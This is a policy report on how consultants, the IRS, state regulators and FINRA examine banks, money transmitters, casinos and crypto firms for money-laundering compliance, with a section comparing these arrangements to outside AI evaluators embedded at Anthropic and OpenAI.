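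### How a lookback works, and where the bank can steer it

Suppose the caterer's bank used a filter that missed most structured cash deposits for two years, and its agency wants a lookback.

The agency starts by drafting a consent order. The bank has to agree to it, so its lawyers can negotiate how far back the review goes. The agency also decides whether the bank needs an independent consultant. According to Orrick's *OCC Establishes Standards For Independent Consultants Required Under Enforcement Actions* (2013), the OCC considers how severe the violations are, how critical the faulty function is, and whether it trusts management to find and correct violations on time. It also considers what the bank has already done, so a bank that has started its own review can argue that it doesn't need a consultant.

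If the agency insists on a consultant, the bank picks one and submits the name and the proposed contract. The agency can object, but it doesn't normally draw up the list of candidates, so the bank can put forward a firm it already knows.

The consultant then writes a plan that sets the period, the accounts and the kinds of transaction to search. Here the plan covers two years and 40,000 business accounts that handle cash. The consultant depends on the bank to disclose what data exist and to provide them. If nobody mentions that six branches kept their records on a separate system, the review will miss those branches.

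Nobody can read every transaction, so the consultant runs filters over the data. A filter for three or more cash deposits of $5,000 to $10,000 within ten days might produce 6,000 alerts, and raising the lower limit to $7,000 might cut that to 2,500. The bank can argue that the narrower filter avoids wasted work, but that filter would also miss deposits just below the new limit.

Analysts then read the alerts. Suppose they dismiss 5,400 of the 6,000 and investigate the other 600. They often have to ask the bank's employees for explanations. For example, an account officer may remember that a customer sold a truck that month, but the analyst can't always verify the sale.

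The consultant might recommend suspicious activity reports on 150 customers, but the bank files them and may first try to persuade the consultant to drop some. A report on two-year-old deposits is less useful than a prompt one, but it can still connect a suspect to an account.

Finally, the consultant reports its methods and findings to the board and the agency. The bank normally sees a draft so that it can correct factual errors, but it can also ask for softer wording. It has a strong reason to ask, because the agency may extend the review to earlier years if it dislikes the results.

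### Three consultants in New York

DFS supervises state-chartered banks and the New York branches of many foreign banks. Its three cases concerned past reviews of dollar payments, including payments for customers in countries under US sanctions.

Standard Chartered, a British bank, signed a written agreement with its US regulators in October 2004 and hired Deloitte to do the independent review the agreement required. In an August 2012 order against the bank, DFS alleged that Deloitte had agreed to delete references to payments that could reveal the bank's business with Iran. Fulcrum (2012) quotes an email from the order in which a Deloitte partner admitted to drafting a "watered-down version" because the matter was "too politically sensitive for both SCB and Deloitte".

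The June 2013 settlement with Deloitte's financial advisory arm covered narrower and less serious conduct than the cover-up alleged in 2012. Deloitte removed a recommendation about cover payments from its final report mainly because Standard Chartered objected, according to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*. In a cover payment, the US bank that handles the dollars may not see who is really paying whom. Deloitte had also given Standard Chartered confidential information about other client banks. It paid $10 million and stayed out of consulting work at DFS-regulated institutions for a year. Associated Press' *NY regulators fault Deloitte's bank consulting* (2013) reported that investigators found no evidence that Deloitte had helped the bank launder money.

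PwC made a more damaging change to its report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ. The bank had hired PwC to search its past dollar payments for any involving sanctioned countries. During the review, PwC learned that the bank had told employees to omit details that would identify those countries from payment messages. According to the 2014 settlement, PwC wrote in a draft that it would have used a different approach if it had known this at the start. At the bank's request, PwC replaced that sentence with one stating that the instructions had not affected the completeness of its data. A regulator who read the final version would have had more confidence in the search than PwC expressed in its draft.

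PwC paid $25 million and accepted a two-year suspension from consulting for DFS-regulated institutions (Duhaime, *PwC settles with New York bank regulator*, 2014). The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ had paid DFS $250 million in 2013 over the underlying transactions, and in November 2014 it paid another $315 million for pressuring PwC. British regulators later fined the bank and a sister company a total of £26.8 million for not being open with them about the New York case (Prudential Regulation Authority, *PRA imposes fines on The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ Limited*, 2017).

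Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ's *BTMU Reaches Settlement with New York State Department of Financial Services* (2014) describes the original review as part of a voluntary investigation. A bank that volunteers for a lookback can choose its consultant without an agency's approval, so voluntary reviews deserve at least as much suspicion as those an agency orders.

The third case again involved Standard Chartered, which had hired Promontory Financial Group to review its transactions between 2009 and 2011. DFS accused Promontory of softening language and leaving out terms that might alarm regulators, sometimes at the request of the bank or its lawyers and sometimes on its own initiative. Promontory first contested the findings, but in August 2015 it agreed to pay $15 million and, for six months, to take no new work that needed DFS's permission to see confidential information. It also accepted that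 some of its work had not met DFS's current requirements for consultants.

Export Law Blog's *NYDFS Disciplines Consulting Group for Engaging in Legal Analysis* calls the Promontory case an overreach, on the grounds that the consultant changed some words at the request of the bank's outside counsel. Lawyers have legitimate corrections to make. For instance, a consultant might misread the exemptions that determined whether a payment to Iran was illegal. But a regulator who receives only the final report can't tell whether the lawyers' changes corrected legal errors or were favors to the bank.

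We can't tell from these three cases how often consultants soften their reports, because one regulator brought all of them, two involved the same bank, and all ended in settlements that no court tested. The changes to the reports took years to become public. DFS settled with Deloitte about eight years after the firm's work, with PwC after about six, and with Promontory after at least four. In each case, someone reading only the final report would not have found the change.

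### Two billion dollars of foreclosure reviews

Bank regulators' largest use of consultants concerned foreclosures, not money laundering. After the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage companies used faulty or falsified paperwork to foreclose on some homeowners. In April 2011 federal agencies ordered 14 of these companies to hire consultants to look for borrowers harmed in foreclosures during 2009 and 2010. About four million borrowers could ask for a review.

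The Independent Foreclosure Review was so slow that the agencies gave up on most of it in early 2013. Thirteen companies instead agreed to provide $9.3 billion, including $3.6 billion in cash for borrowers. By then the consultants had earned about $2 billion, more than half of what the borrowers would receive in cash.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in March 2013 that the agencies had given the consultants overly broad guidance and done little to check that they worked consistently. Two borrowers with the same complaint could therefore get different answers, depending on which consultant read the file. The auditor also blamed the complexity of the reviews. Independence was not the only problem, since even an honest consultant with vague instructions would have produced results that the agencies couldn't compare.

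Daniel Stipano, then the OCC's deputy chief counsel, defended the agency's wider use of consultants at a Senate hearing that April. Stipano (2013) argued that the foreclosure review differed substantially from the agency's usual practice, which he thought had generally worked well, according to FindKnowDo. A typical lookback is indeed much smaller and involves one bank. But Stipano worked for the agency that chose the consultants' role, and the reports that could confirm his judgment are confidential.

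### Does the client's money capture the consultant?

A checker is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the party it checks. The argument that this happens to consultants is that the bank pays them, they want repeat work, and the regulator has too few staff to check their results.

The first premise is true, but payment can give a consultant conflicting incentives. At two hours per alert and $150 an hour, the hypothetical lookback would earn the consultant $1.8 million for 6,000 alerts but $750,000 for 2,500. A consultant that bills by the hour therefore has a reason to search widely, against the bank's wishes, but it may then soften its report of what it found. The foreclosure review is an example of high fees, and the New York cases are examples of softened reports.

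The best evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment there. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had some of the readings measured again. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution.

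The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether payment, assignment or remeasurement had the largest effect. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgment that a transaction is suspicious, on which two honest analysts may disagree. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that professional pride alone keeps paid checkers honest.

The effect of repeat work on consultants' independence is harder to assess. Deloitte could leak information about other banks only because they were also its clients, and a firm known for harsh reports might lose all its bank clients. But consultants also need regulators to accept them, and DFS's suspensions threatened the income that depends on that acceptance. For Deloitte and PwC, which earn billions of dollars a year, the suspensions were probably a greater deterrent than the fines. Promontory had even closer ties to regulators.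 A former Comptroller of the Currency founded the firm, and it employed many former senior regulators, according to Vedder Price's *Understanding the Promontory Agreement*. Vedder Price, a law firm that has referred clients to Promontory, presents these ties as a sign of quality. They may also lead examiners to trust a former boss's report too readily.

An agency doesn't have the staff to redo a whole lookback, which is often why it wanted a consultant, but it can check a sample. If an examiner rereads 300 of the 5,400 dismissed alerts, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, which means fewer than about 54 wrongly dismissed alerts. At two hours per alert, this would take one examiner 15 weeks. The check wouldn't reveal anything the filters missed, so the examiner should also run a different filter on some of the data.

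The Federal Reserve's experience also suggests that agencies have some choice about whether to require consultants. Its representative told the same Senate hearing that it did not often require them in its enforcement actions, whereas the OCC said it had done so in a significant number of cases.

### Remedies

The OCC tightened its own practice seven months after the hearing. Its *Use and Review of Independent Consultants in Enforcement Actions* (2013) sets standards for deciding whether a bank needs a consultant, assessing the candidate's expertise and conflicts of interest, and overseeing the work. The bank still chooses and pays the consultant. According to Mondaq, the OCC verifies that the bank has fixed its problems by reviewing the consultant's written report to the board. This is a weak point because the New York consultants made their changes in their written reports.

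Just over three years later, the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OCC Established Standards for and Provides Oversight of Banks' Use* (2017) audited how the OCC had applied its guidance and reached the favorable conclusion stated in its title. The audit is stronger evidence that the OCC has a process and uses it than that the consultants reach the right conclusions.

Regulators could choose the consultant themselves. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm and then charge the firm for the review. The bank then can't pick a friendly reviewer, but the agency could abuse its power to choose, for example by favoring consultancies that employ its former staff. Random assignment from an approved list, as in Gujarat, would limit that danger, but it works best when many consultancies can do the job, and few may know how to review a global bank.

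A cooling-off period bars the consultant from other work for the same bank for some time before or after the review. This weakens the consultant's incentive to please that bank in the hope of future work, but not the incentive to attract other banks, which may hear that the consultant was easy to deal with. It also leaves fewer consultants eligible for the review. In its settlement with Deloitte, DFS took the milder step of requiring the firm to disclose any work it had done for a bank in the previous three years.

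With pooled funding, all banks would pay into a common fund and the regulator would pay the consultants from it, much as brokers fund the industry body that examines them. No bank could then withhold a fee from a critical consultant. But careful banks would partly pay for the failures of careless ones. The regulator could avoid this by billing the bank under review and holding the money itself.

Having the consultant report directly to the examiner, as TD's consent order already requires, is the cheapest of these remedies and would have helped in all three New York cases. But management can still influence earlier drafts. An agency could prevent most of that influence by requiring the consultant to send every draft to the examiner and the board at the same time, with the bank's comments in writing. The bank could still complain by telephone, but a warning that disappeared between drafts would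 be hard to explain. A compute regulator that ordered a provider to search old rental records for forbidden customers could adopt this rule at little cost. It could then recheck a random sample of the customers the consultant had cleared.

### Outside evaluators inside AI laboratories

AI companies have recently begun to invite outside evaluators to work in their offices, which raises the same questions about who chooses the reviewers, who pays them and who controls the text of their reports. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these evaluators to bank examiners who work on site. Their access is comparable, but they have less authority, because Anthropic can withdraw its invitation,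 while a bank can't make its examiners leave.

One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that an evaluator holds no equity in the company. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from AI companies. Anthropic can require redactions in METR's reports, though *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that it can't veto them.

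The first major report showed how much that matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Unlike readers of PwC's final report, who had no sign that anything was missing, METR's readers can see where the gaps are, but they still have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows.

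In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, are among the most detailed. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models. The table compares Transluce's terms with METR's at Anthropic and with those of a bank's consultant.

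| | Bank's consultant | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The bank, if the agency doesn't object | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | OpenAI, which must also approve each person |
| Who pays | The bank | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What the company can keep from the public | Normally the whole report | Non-public information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
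| Who outside management gets the full findings | The board and the agency | Nobody is entitled to them | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026), let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. The limit on using what employees say is stricter than in a bank examination, where examiners can use such information without asking the bank to confirm it.

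METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained using rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI grants. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will publish some findings, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which would make Goodfire the closest to a bank's ordinary consultant.

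In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but the four assessors have less than he promised. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to employee-level access. Many safety researchers think the program falls far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and it will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

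Because METR and Transluce take no fees, these arrangements avoid the most obvious part of the capture argument. But the evaluators still want to be invited back, and a harsh report could put that at risk. Transluce, for example, hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. The companies also decide what the evaluators see, and no public agency is entitled to the unredacted findings. A bank's consultant is less independent of its client, but an examiner can demand the consultant's working papers and question the bank's staff.

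## Bringing casinos, money transmitters and crypto exchanges under examination

Banks already had federal supervisors when Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, but casinos and money transmitters did not, nor did crypto exchanges when they appeared decades later. The Treasury mostly chose the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to examine these businesses. Compute providers also lack a comparable supervisor, so these industries are in some ways a closer precedent for them than banks are.

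### How the Treasury adds an industry

The BSA applies to a long list of businesses that the law defines as "financial institutions", but a business on the list doesn't need an AML program until FinCEN writes a rule for it. Travel agencies and car dealers are on the list. When the Government Accountability Office published *Bank Secrecy Act* (2006), FinCEN had not written rules defining which of them to cover, and they are still not among the eleven kinds of business under the program rules.

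The Treasury can also add a business to the list, but according to FinCEN (2025), the business's activity must be "similar to, related to, or a substitute for" what a listed institution does. It would be hard to argue that renting out chips meets this test, so a compute scheme would need a different legal basis.

A separate regulation, 31 CFR 1010.810, determines who examines each industry. It puts FinCEN in overall charge and assigns banks to the agencies that already supervise them. The IRS examines every financial institution that no federal bank supervisor examines, except securities brokers, mutual funds and some commodities firms. So when FinCEN extends its rules to an industry that has no federal supervisor, the IRS becomes the examiner by default, whether or not its staff understand the business. *Treasury Directive 15-41* made a similar assignment in 1992.

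FinCEN delegated only the power to examine to the IRS, according to the IRS manual. IRS managers can issue a summons for a firm's records, but only FinCEN can impose civil penalties for breaking the program and reporting rules. An IRS examiner who finds violations can send the firm a letter, refer the case to FinCEN, or pass it to the IRS's criminal investigators.

### The IRS as examiner

In 2006 the IRS did not know which firms it was supposed to examine. GAO found that the IRS had about 107,000 possible ones in its database. A FinCEN study estimated that there were up to 200,000 money services businesses alone, a category that includes money transmitters, check cashers, currency exchangers and sellers of money orders. That estimate was unreliable because only 10% of the businesses surveyed had replied. The IRS also could not say how many of the 107,000 in its own database were subject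 to the law. Many money services businesses were grocery stores, gas stations or liquor stores that cashed checks as a sideline. IRS staff looked for them in the yellow pages and on the internet. Tax returns might have revealed more, but the law barred the IRS from using them for this purpose.

The IRS completed 3,712 examinations in 2005, covering 3.5% of the businesses in its database. At that rate, a business would be examined about once every 29 years. Examinations took an average of 49 hours each.

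Until October 2004, IRS tax examiners did BSA examinations part-time. The IRS then set up a dedicated office with more than 300 staff. GAO thought the new office had made the examinations more consistent, but found that the IRS had no way to measure how many businesses complied. The IRS also lacked a manual like the FFIEC's to show businesses what it expected. FinCEN published one for money services businesses in 2008.

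The IRS was completing about 7,700 examinations a year by the period covered in *The Internal Revenue Service's Bank Secrecy Act Program Has Minimal Impact* (2018), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. The table gives the report's figures for the main kinds of business in fiscal years 2014 to 2016.

| Type of business | Examinations planned | Examinations completed |
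|---|---|---|
| Agents of money transmitters | 6,677 | 8,313 |
| Check cashers | 12,396 | 8,305 |
| Sellers of money orders, traveler's checks and stored value | 3,399 | 4,425 |
| Money transmitters themselves | 0 | 204 |
| Casinos and card clubs | 174 | 203 |
| Currency exchangers | 78 | 193 |
| Dealers in precious metals and stones | 33 | 161 |
| Virtual currency businesses | 7 | 8 |

The IRS also planned 127 examinations at companies' headquarters but recorded none in that category, so some of the 204 examinations of money transmitters may have been headquarters examinations.

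TIGTA drew a random sample of 140 completed examinations and found violations in 105 of them, or 75%. Examiners tend to pick businesses they consider risky, so this rate may not hold for all such businesses. All 105 businesses got only a letter listing their violations, and the IRS referred none of them to FinCEN. The IRS had already examined 43 of the 105 within the previous few years and found violations at 41, of which 26 had now repeated the same violation. TIGTA thought these 26 cases looked willful and should have gone to FinCEN.

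Two examiners told TIGTA that such reviews were a "waste of time". The law allows a fine of up to $500 for each negligent violation, but FinCEN imposed no such fines in those three years. TIGTA calculated that the 105 businesses could have owed $191,500, or about $1,800 each, which might have mattered to a small store. It recommended that the IRS either discuss getting penalty powers with FinCEN or move its staff to more productive work. The IRS disagreed, and FinCEN wanted to keep control of even small penalties so that all its delegated examiners would treat firms consistently. That aim is reasonable, but a business has little reason to change if a repeat violation only brings the same letter again.

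The examinations did help the IRS collect taxes. In 2005 its BSA examiners referred 10 cases to FinCEN and 1,572 to tax examiners. In fiscal years 2014 to 2016, tax examiners closed 2,992 examinations that began with such referrals and assessed $226 million. Some of that may have come from unrelated examinations, and most of it was still in collection. TIGTA estimated that the BSA examinations cost $84 million in labor. The program may have been worthwhile for the Treasury even if it did little for AML compliance. A compute regulator inside an agency with a different main job could likewise end up serving that job more than its own.

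### Casinos

A launderer can buy chips with cash, gamble a little, and exchange the remaining chips for a casino check that looks like winnings. Casinos also hold deposits, lend money and send wires. In the early 1980s investigators found drug traffickers using these services, and a presidential commission on organized crime drew attention to money laundering in 1984. The Treasury classified casinos as financial institutions by regulation in February 1985, and Congress wrote that classification into law in 1994. The anti-money-laundering duties apply to casinos with more than $1 million a year in gaming revenue, according to the IRS's *FAQs for Indian tribal governments regarding jurisdiction and enforcement*.

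Nevada, the center of the industry, got an exemption from the federal rule. Its gaming regulators wrote their own rules, called Regulation 6A, and examined the casinos themselves. Nevada was stricter in one respect, banning some large exchanges of cash for cash that federal rules only required casinos to report. The exemption ended in mid-2007, 22 years after the federal rule, and the IRS began examining Nevada's casinos too. By then federal law required casinos to run AML programs, so Nevada had less reason to keep a separate system.

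Federal duties to report suspicious activity also came late. From 1985, a casino outside Nevada had to report a customer who paid $12,000 in cash, but until 2003 no federal rule required it to report a customer who bought $9,000 of chips, placed no bets and asked for a check.

The United States has roughly 1,000 casinos, and the IRS examined about 68 a year in fiscal years 2014 to 2016, or each casino about once every 15 years on average. The IRS could find casinos comparatively easily because nearly all have a state or tribal regulator. But TIGTA reported in 2008 that the IRS's database of tribal businesses was incomplete and inaccurate. The BSA examiners also had no regular way of telling the IRS office that deals with tribes why they had chosen certain businesses or what they had found.

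Penalties were also slow. In 2015 FinCEN fined the Trump Taj Mahal, a casino in Atlantic City, $10 million for violations that included failing to report suspicious transactions. Examiners had cited the casino repeatedly since 2003, and it had already paid a penalty over currency reports in 1998.

### Money transmitters

In the mid-1990s investigators in New York noticed that small storefronts were sending far more money to Colombia than local Colombian families were likely to earn. In August 1996 the Treasury temporarily ordered transmitters in the area to report the sender and recipient of any cash transfer to Colombia of $750 or more. Transfers to Colombia fell by about 30%. This is unusually direct evidence that a reporting duty can deter launderers. However, customs officers also began seizing more smuggled cash, which suggests that some launderers switched methods.

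The Treasury has since used similar orders elsewhere. In March 2025 it required money services businesses in parts of California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200, then raised the threshold to $1,000 in September, according to BDO (2026). Businesses in southern California won an injunction, which an appeals court upheld in July 2026.

Permanent rules took longer. In 1994, Congress called for money services businesses to register. FinCEN issued the rule in 1999, and businesses had until the end of 2001 to comply. They had to report suspicious activity starting in 2002. The IRS did not have dedicated examiners until late 2004, ten years after the law.

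The register has a large gap, because a shop that acts only as an agent for another company does not have to register. A transmitter with 60 agents registers once, although the agents take the cash and meet the customers. Businesses are also generally exempt if they handle no more than $1,000 per person per day. The Treasury's inspector general found that owners misunderstood these rules, and often only a visit could settle whether a shop was exempt. IRS officials wanted agents to register too, but FinCEN told GAO that its first priority was making the existing list accurate.

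The IRS then spent most of its time on agents. In fiscal years 2014 to 2016 it completed about 40 examinations of agents for every examination of a transmitter, even though the transmitter designs the monitoring and decides which agents to keep. In January 2017 Western Union, one of the largest transmitters, admitted to AML failures and agreed to pay $586 million. It had kept agents despite evidence that some were helping fraudsters. An examiner who visited one of those agents' shops might have caught a dishonest owner, but examiners had to go to headquarters to find out why the company kept him.

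State regulators have developed a better way to examine money transmitters. Nearly every state licenses them, so the regulator has a list of firms and can revoke a license, and the firm usually pays for its own supervision. But a national company might face dozens of separate examinations, so states began to examine large companies jointly. In 2014 Congress made it easier for the Treasury to rely on state examinations. In 2020 the states introduced One Company, One Exam, a program in which one team examines a company on behalf of many states, for 78 of the largest payments and cryptocurrency companies.

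Cooperation between the states and the IRS started less smoothly. GAO reviewed their first agreements in 2006 and found that the states defined the business differently and that IRS staff had to gather by hand much of the information they had promised to share. The agreements were too new for GAO to judge whether they had benefited the states or the IRS.

### Crypto exchanges and stablecoins

FinCEN brought crypto exchanges under the BSA without writing a new rule. Under guidance it issued in March 2013, a company that exchanges virtual currency for dollars or for another virtual currency is a money transmitter, but a person who only uses the currency to buy things is not. Exchanges therefore had to register, run an AML program and report suspicious activity, and the IRS became their examiner.

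Investigators moved faster than the IRS's examiners. Two months after the guidance, federal agents seized US accounts connected with Mt. Gox, then the largest bitcoin exchange, because it had not registered. FinCEN fined Ripple Labs $700,000 in 2015, its first civil penalty against a virtual currency exchanger. In 2017 it fined BTC-e, a foreign crypto exchange popular with criminals, $110 million.

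The IRS first included virtual currency in its annual examination plan for fiscal 2016. TIGTA found that the IRS planned 12 examinations the next year and completed six. In August 2017 the IRS database contained 115 virtual currency cases, of which 96 were still waiting for an examiner and 10 were under way. A later TIGTA report found few known open examinations of exchanges in October 2018. More than five years after the guidance, federal examiners still did not examine exchanges regularly the way they examined banks.

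Exchanges grew faster than their compliance staff. At one point Bittrex, a US exchange, had two employees with minimal training checking more than 20,000 transactions a day by hand, in addition to their other duties. FinCEN fined it $29 million in 2022. Binance, whose later settlement is described above, had not registered with FinCEN.

New York has required a special license for virtual currency businesses since 2015, and its Department of Financial Services examines the license holders. An examination of Coinbase, the largest US exchange, led to an investigation which found that the company had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by late 2021. In 2023 Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million fine and spend another $50 million on compliance. Licensing and examination did not prevent the backlog, but they gave a regulator that could impose penalties regular access to the company's records.

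Congress started with licensing when it regulated stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires US issuers of payment stablecoins to get approval from a federal or state regulator, which will supervise them. It also makes these issuers financial institutions under the BSA. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reported in October that the OCC's main rule will take effect on 18 January 2027, the same day as the Act. The OCC left the AML and sanctions requirements to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury. FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office had proposed their own requirements in April.

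Under the proposals, a stablecoin issuer would have to identify people who buy tokens from it or redeem them, but not everyone who later trades those tokens. FinCEN and the banking agencies considered identifying everyone unfeasible, Sanneh (2026) reported in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*. But the issuer would have to be able to freeze a token wherever it is, BDO explains. Compute regulators could make a similar distinction for resellers. A cloud provider might not know all of a reseller's customers, but it could still cut off a customer's access to chips if the government had identified that customer.

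FinCEN has dropped another way of following transfers after the first sale. In November 2026 it withdrew a 2020 proposal that would have required institutions to collect and pass on identifying information for smaller cross-border transfers than the current rule covers, and for cryptocurrency transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

### Investment advisers: coverage delayed

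Investment advisers in the United States manage tens of trillions of dollars for their clients. When FinCEN (2024) proposed AML requirements for them, no federal or state rule required them to have an AML program, although some had one voluntarily or because they belonged to a bank. FinCEN had tried to cover them before, most recently in 2015, according to Financial Planning's *Fincen to subject investment advisors to anti-money laundering rules*.

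Investment advisers have long argued that the banks and brokers that hold their clients' money already check for laundering. This is fairly convincing for an adviser who manages a retired couple's brokerage account. It is less convincing for a private fund with foreign investors, because the fund's bank may know the fund and its manager but not the investors.

FinCEN completed the rule in September 2024, set it to take effect in January 2026, and assigned examinations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It then postponed the rule to January 2028, and BDO notes that FinCEN also intends to reconsider the rule's substance. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, warns that the Treasury's deregulation may derail decades of work against laundering through private investments.

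The SEC already registers and examines the larger advisers, so the government would not have to find them. The obstacle is a lack of political support for the duty itself. Courts can also block new duties. A federal court in Texas struck down FinCEN's rule on reporting cash purchases of homes by companies and trusts 18 days after it took effect on 1 March 2026. The government has appealed.

### What cloud providers have in common with these industries

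A regulator can't plan examinations without a reasonably complete list of firms. Casinos were easy to list, but the IRS never had a full list of money services businesses. Large cloud providers are as easy to list as casinos, but smaller companies that rent out a few hundred chips are harder to find, and resellers could become the equivalent of money transmitters' unregistered agents. Sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips would be a good start, but they would miss chips that the first buyer resold. A compute register should cover resellers from the beginning.

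State gaming boards and transmitter regulators had already vetted many of the firms that the BSA later covered, and could threaten to revoke their licenses. No US agency licenses companies simply to rent out AI chips. Export licenses give the government some influence over data centers abroad, but a provider that buys its chips in the United States and keeps them there doesn't need one. Congress could require providers above a certain size to register before they buy advanced chips, which would give a regulator a list of those providers and a registration it could revoke.

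The IRS's slow start with crypto suggests that an existing examination force may not be much use for a new technology. A compute examiner would have to understand usage logs, how chips connect into clusters, and how customers can disguise their activity. But there are few firms to examine. Suppose 20 large providers each needed 1,000 hours of examination a year, about 20 times what the IRS spent on a typical business in 2005. That would take about 12 full-time examiners at 1,700 working hours a year, compared with the 288 full-time staff the IRS's BSA program had in fiscal 2016. A compute regulator could afford to hire specialists if it could compete with what AI companies pay them.

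Firms also need to expect a penalty when examiners find violations. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists three civil penalties, against TD Bank, a California card club and an armored-car company, in a year when about 335,000 institutions and other filers sent it reports. A few large penalties may worry big companies, but they do little to prevent the ordinary violations that IRS examiners kept finding. A $500 fine wouldn't deter a cloud provider either. Examiners of compute providers would need the power to impose moderate fines themselves, scaled to the provider's revenue. It would also help to require examiners to refer every repeated violation to enforcement staff. Such a rule would have sent all 26 repeat offenders in TIGTA's sample to FinCEN.

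## Industry self-regulators as examiners: FINRA

Stockbrokers must run AML programs too, but a private nonprofit corporation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), does most of the checking. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry-funded body that writes rules for its members, examines them and punishes violations under government oversight. In 2026 several AI companies and officials proposed copying FINRA.

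### Compulsory membership and the SEC

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to brokers in general. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business. FINRA had 3,184 member firms in 2025, of which 2,832 were small.

The SEC, the federal securities regulator, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals from its decisions and inspects FINRA. It also examines brokers directly. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress strengthened the SEC's control over self-regulators in 1975 after gaps in their work became apparent.

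### Rule 3310 and a bank's duties

FINRA's AML rule dates from April 2002, six months after the PATRIOT Act made programs mandatory. FINRA's predecessor wrote the rule, and the SEC (2009) approved its transfer into FINRA's rulebook as Rule 3310. The rule requires the same five pillars as a bank's program, but some details differ. The table compares FINRA's *3310. Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Program* with a bank's current duties.

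| | Bank | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the program | The board | A member of senior management, in writing |
| How often someone must test it | No fixed interval | Every calendar year, or every two years for firms without customer accounts |
| Who may not test it | People involved in the functions tested | Those people, the AML officer, and anyone who reports to either |
| Who should receive the test results | The board or a committee mostly of outside directors | Not specified |
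| If the program fails | The agency must issue an order | FINRA may choose what to do |

The fixed testing interval makes it easy to prove that a firm failed to test its program in a given year, but it doesn't guarantee that a test is useful. FINRA's *Anti-Money Laundering, Fraud and Sanctions* lists faults that examiners found, including tests that skipped critical parts of the program, such as the detection of suspicious activity, and testers who lacked independence or qualifications. Some firms had also automatically opened accounts for applicants whose Social Security numbers belonged to dead people.

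Rule 3310 also requires policies that "can be reasonably expected to detect" suspicious transactions. This wording is closer to an outcome standard than the banking agencies' wording, but it still applies to the program's design.

### Examinations, discipline and appeal

FINRA sorts firms into five business models, such as retail and trading, and assigns specialist staff to each. It may add AML specialists to an examination team. It also opens "cause" examinations after complaints or tips, and these resemble investigations more than routine supervision.

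FINRA examines about 1,000 firms a year, so the average firm is examined roughly every three years. Until recently the longest interval was four years. *Strengthening Our Exam Program Through Innovation and Transparency*, by FINRA's head of examinations, Reese, explains that some lower-risk firms now wait six years, although staff monitor them in between. A new member gets its first examination within six months. Firms now learn in advance which quarter their examination will fall in, and since March 2026 they can ask for written preliminary findings during the examination. Early findings let a firm fix problems sooner, but also give it more time to dispute them.

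If examiners find serious deficiencies, they refer the firm to FINRA's enforcement department. Most cases settle. A panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, hears the rest. The firm can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm or an individual.

FINRA keeps its examination reports confidential, as bank examiners do, but it publishes its disciplinary actions and an annual report on common faults. Outsiders can therefore learn about many medium-sized failures that a banking agency would handle privately.

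### Three cases

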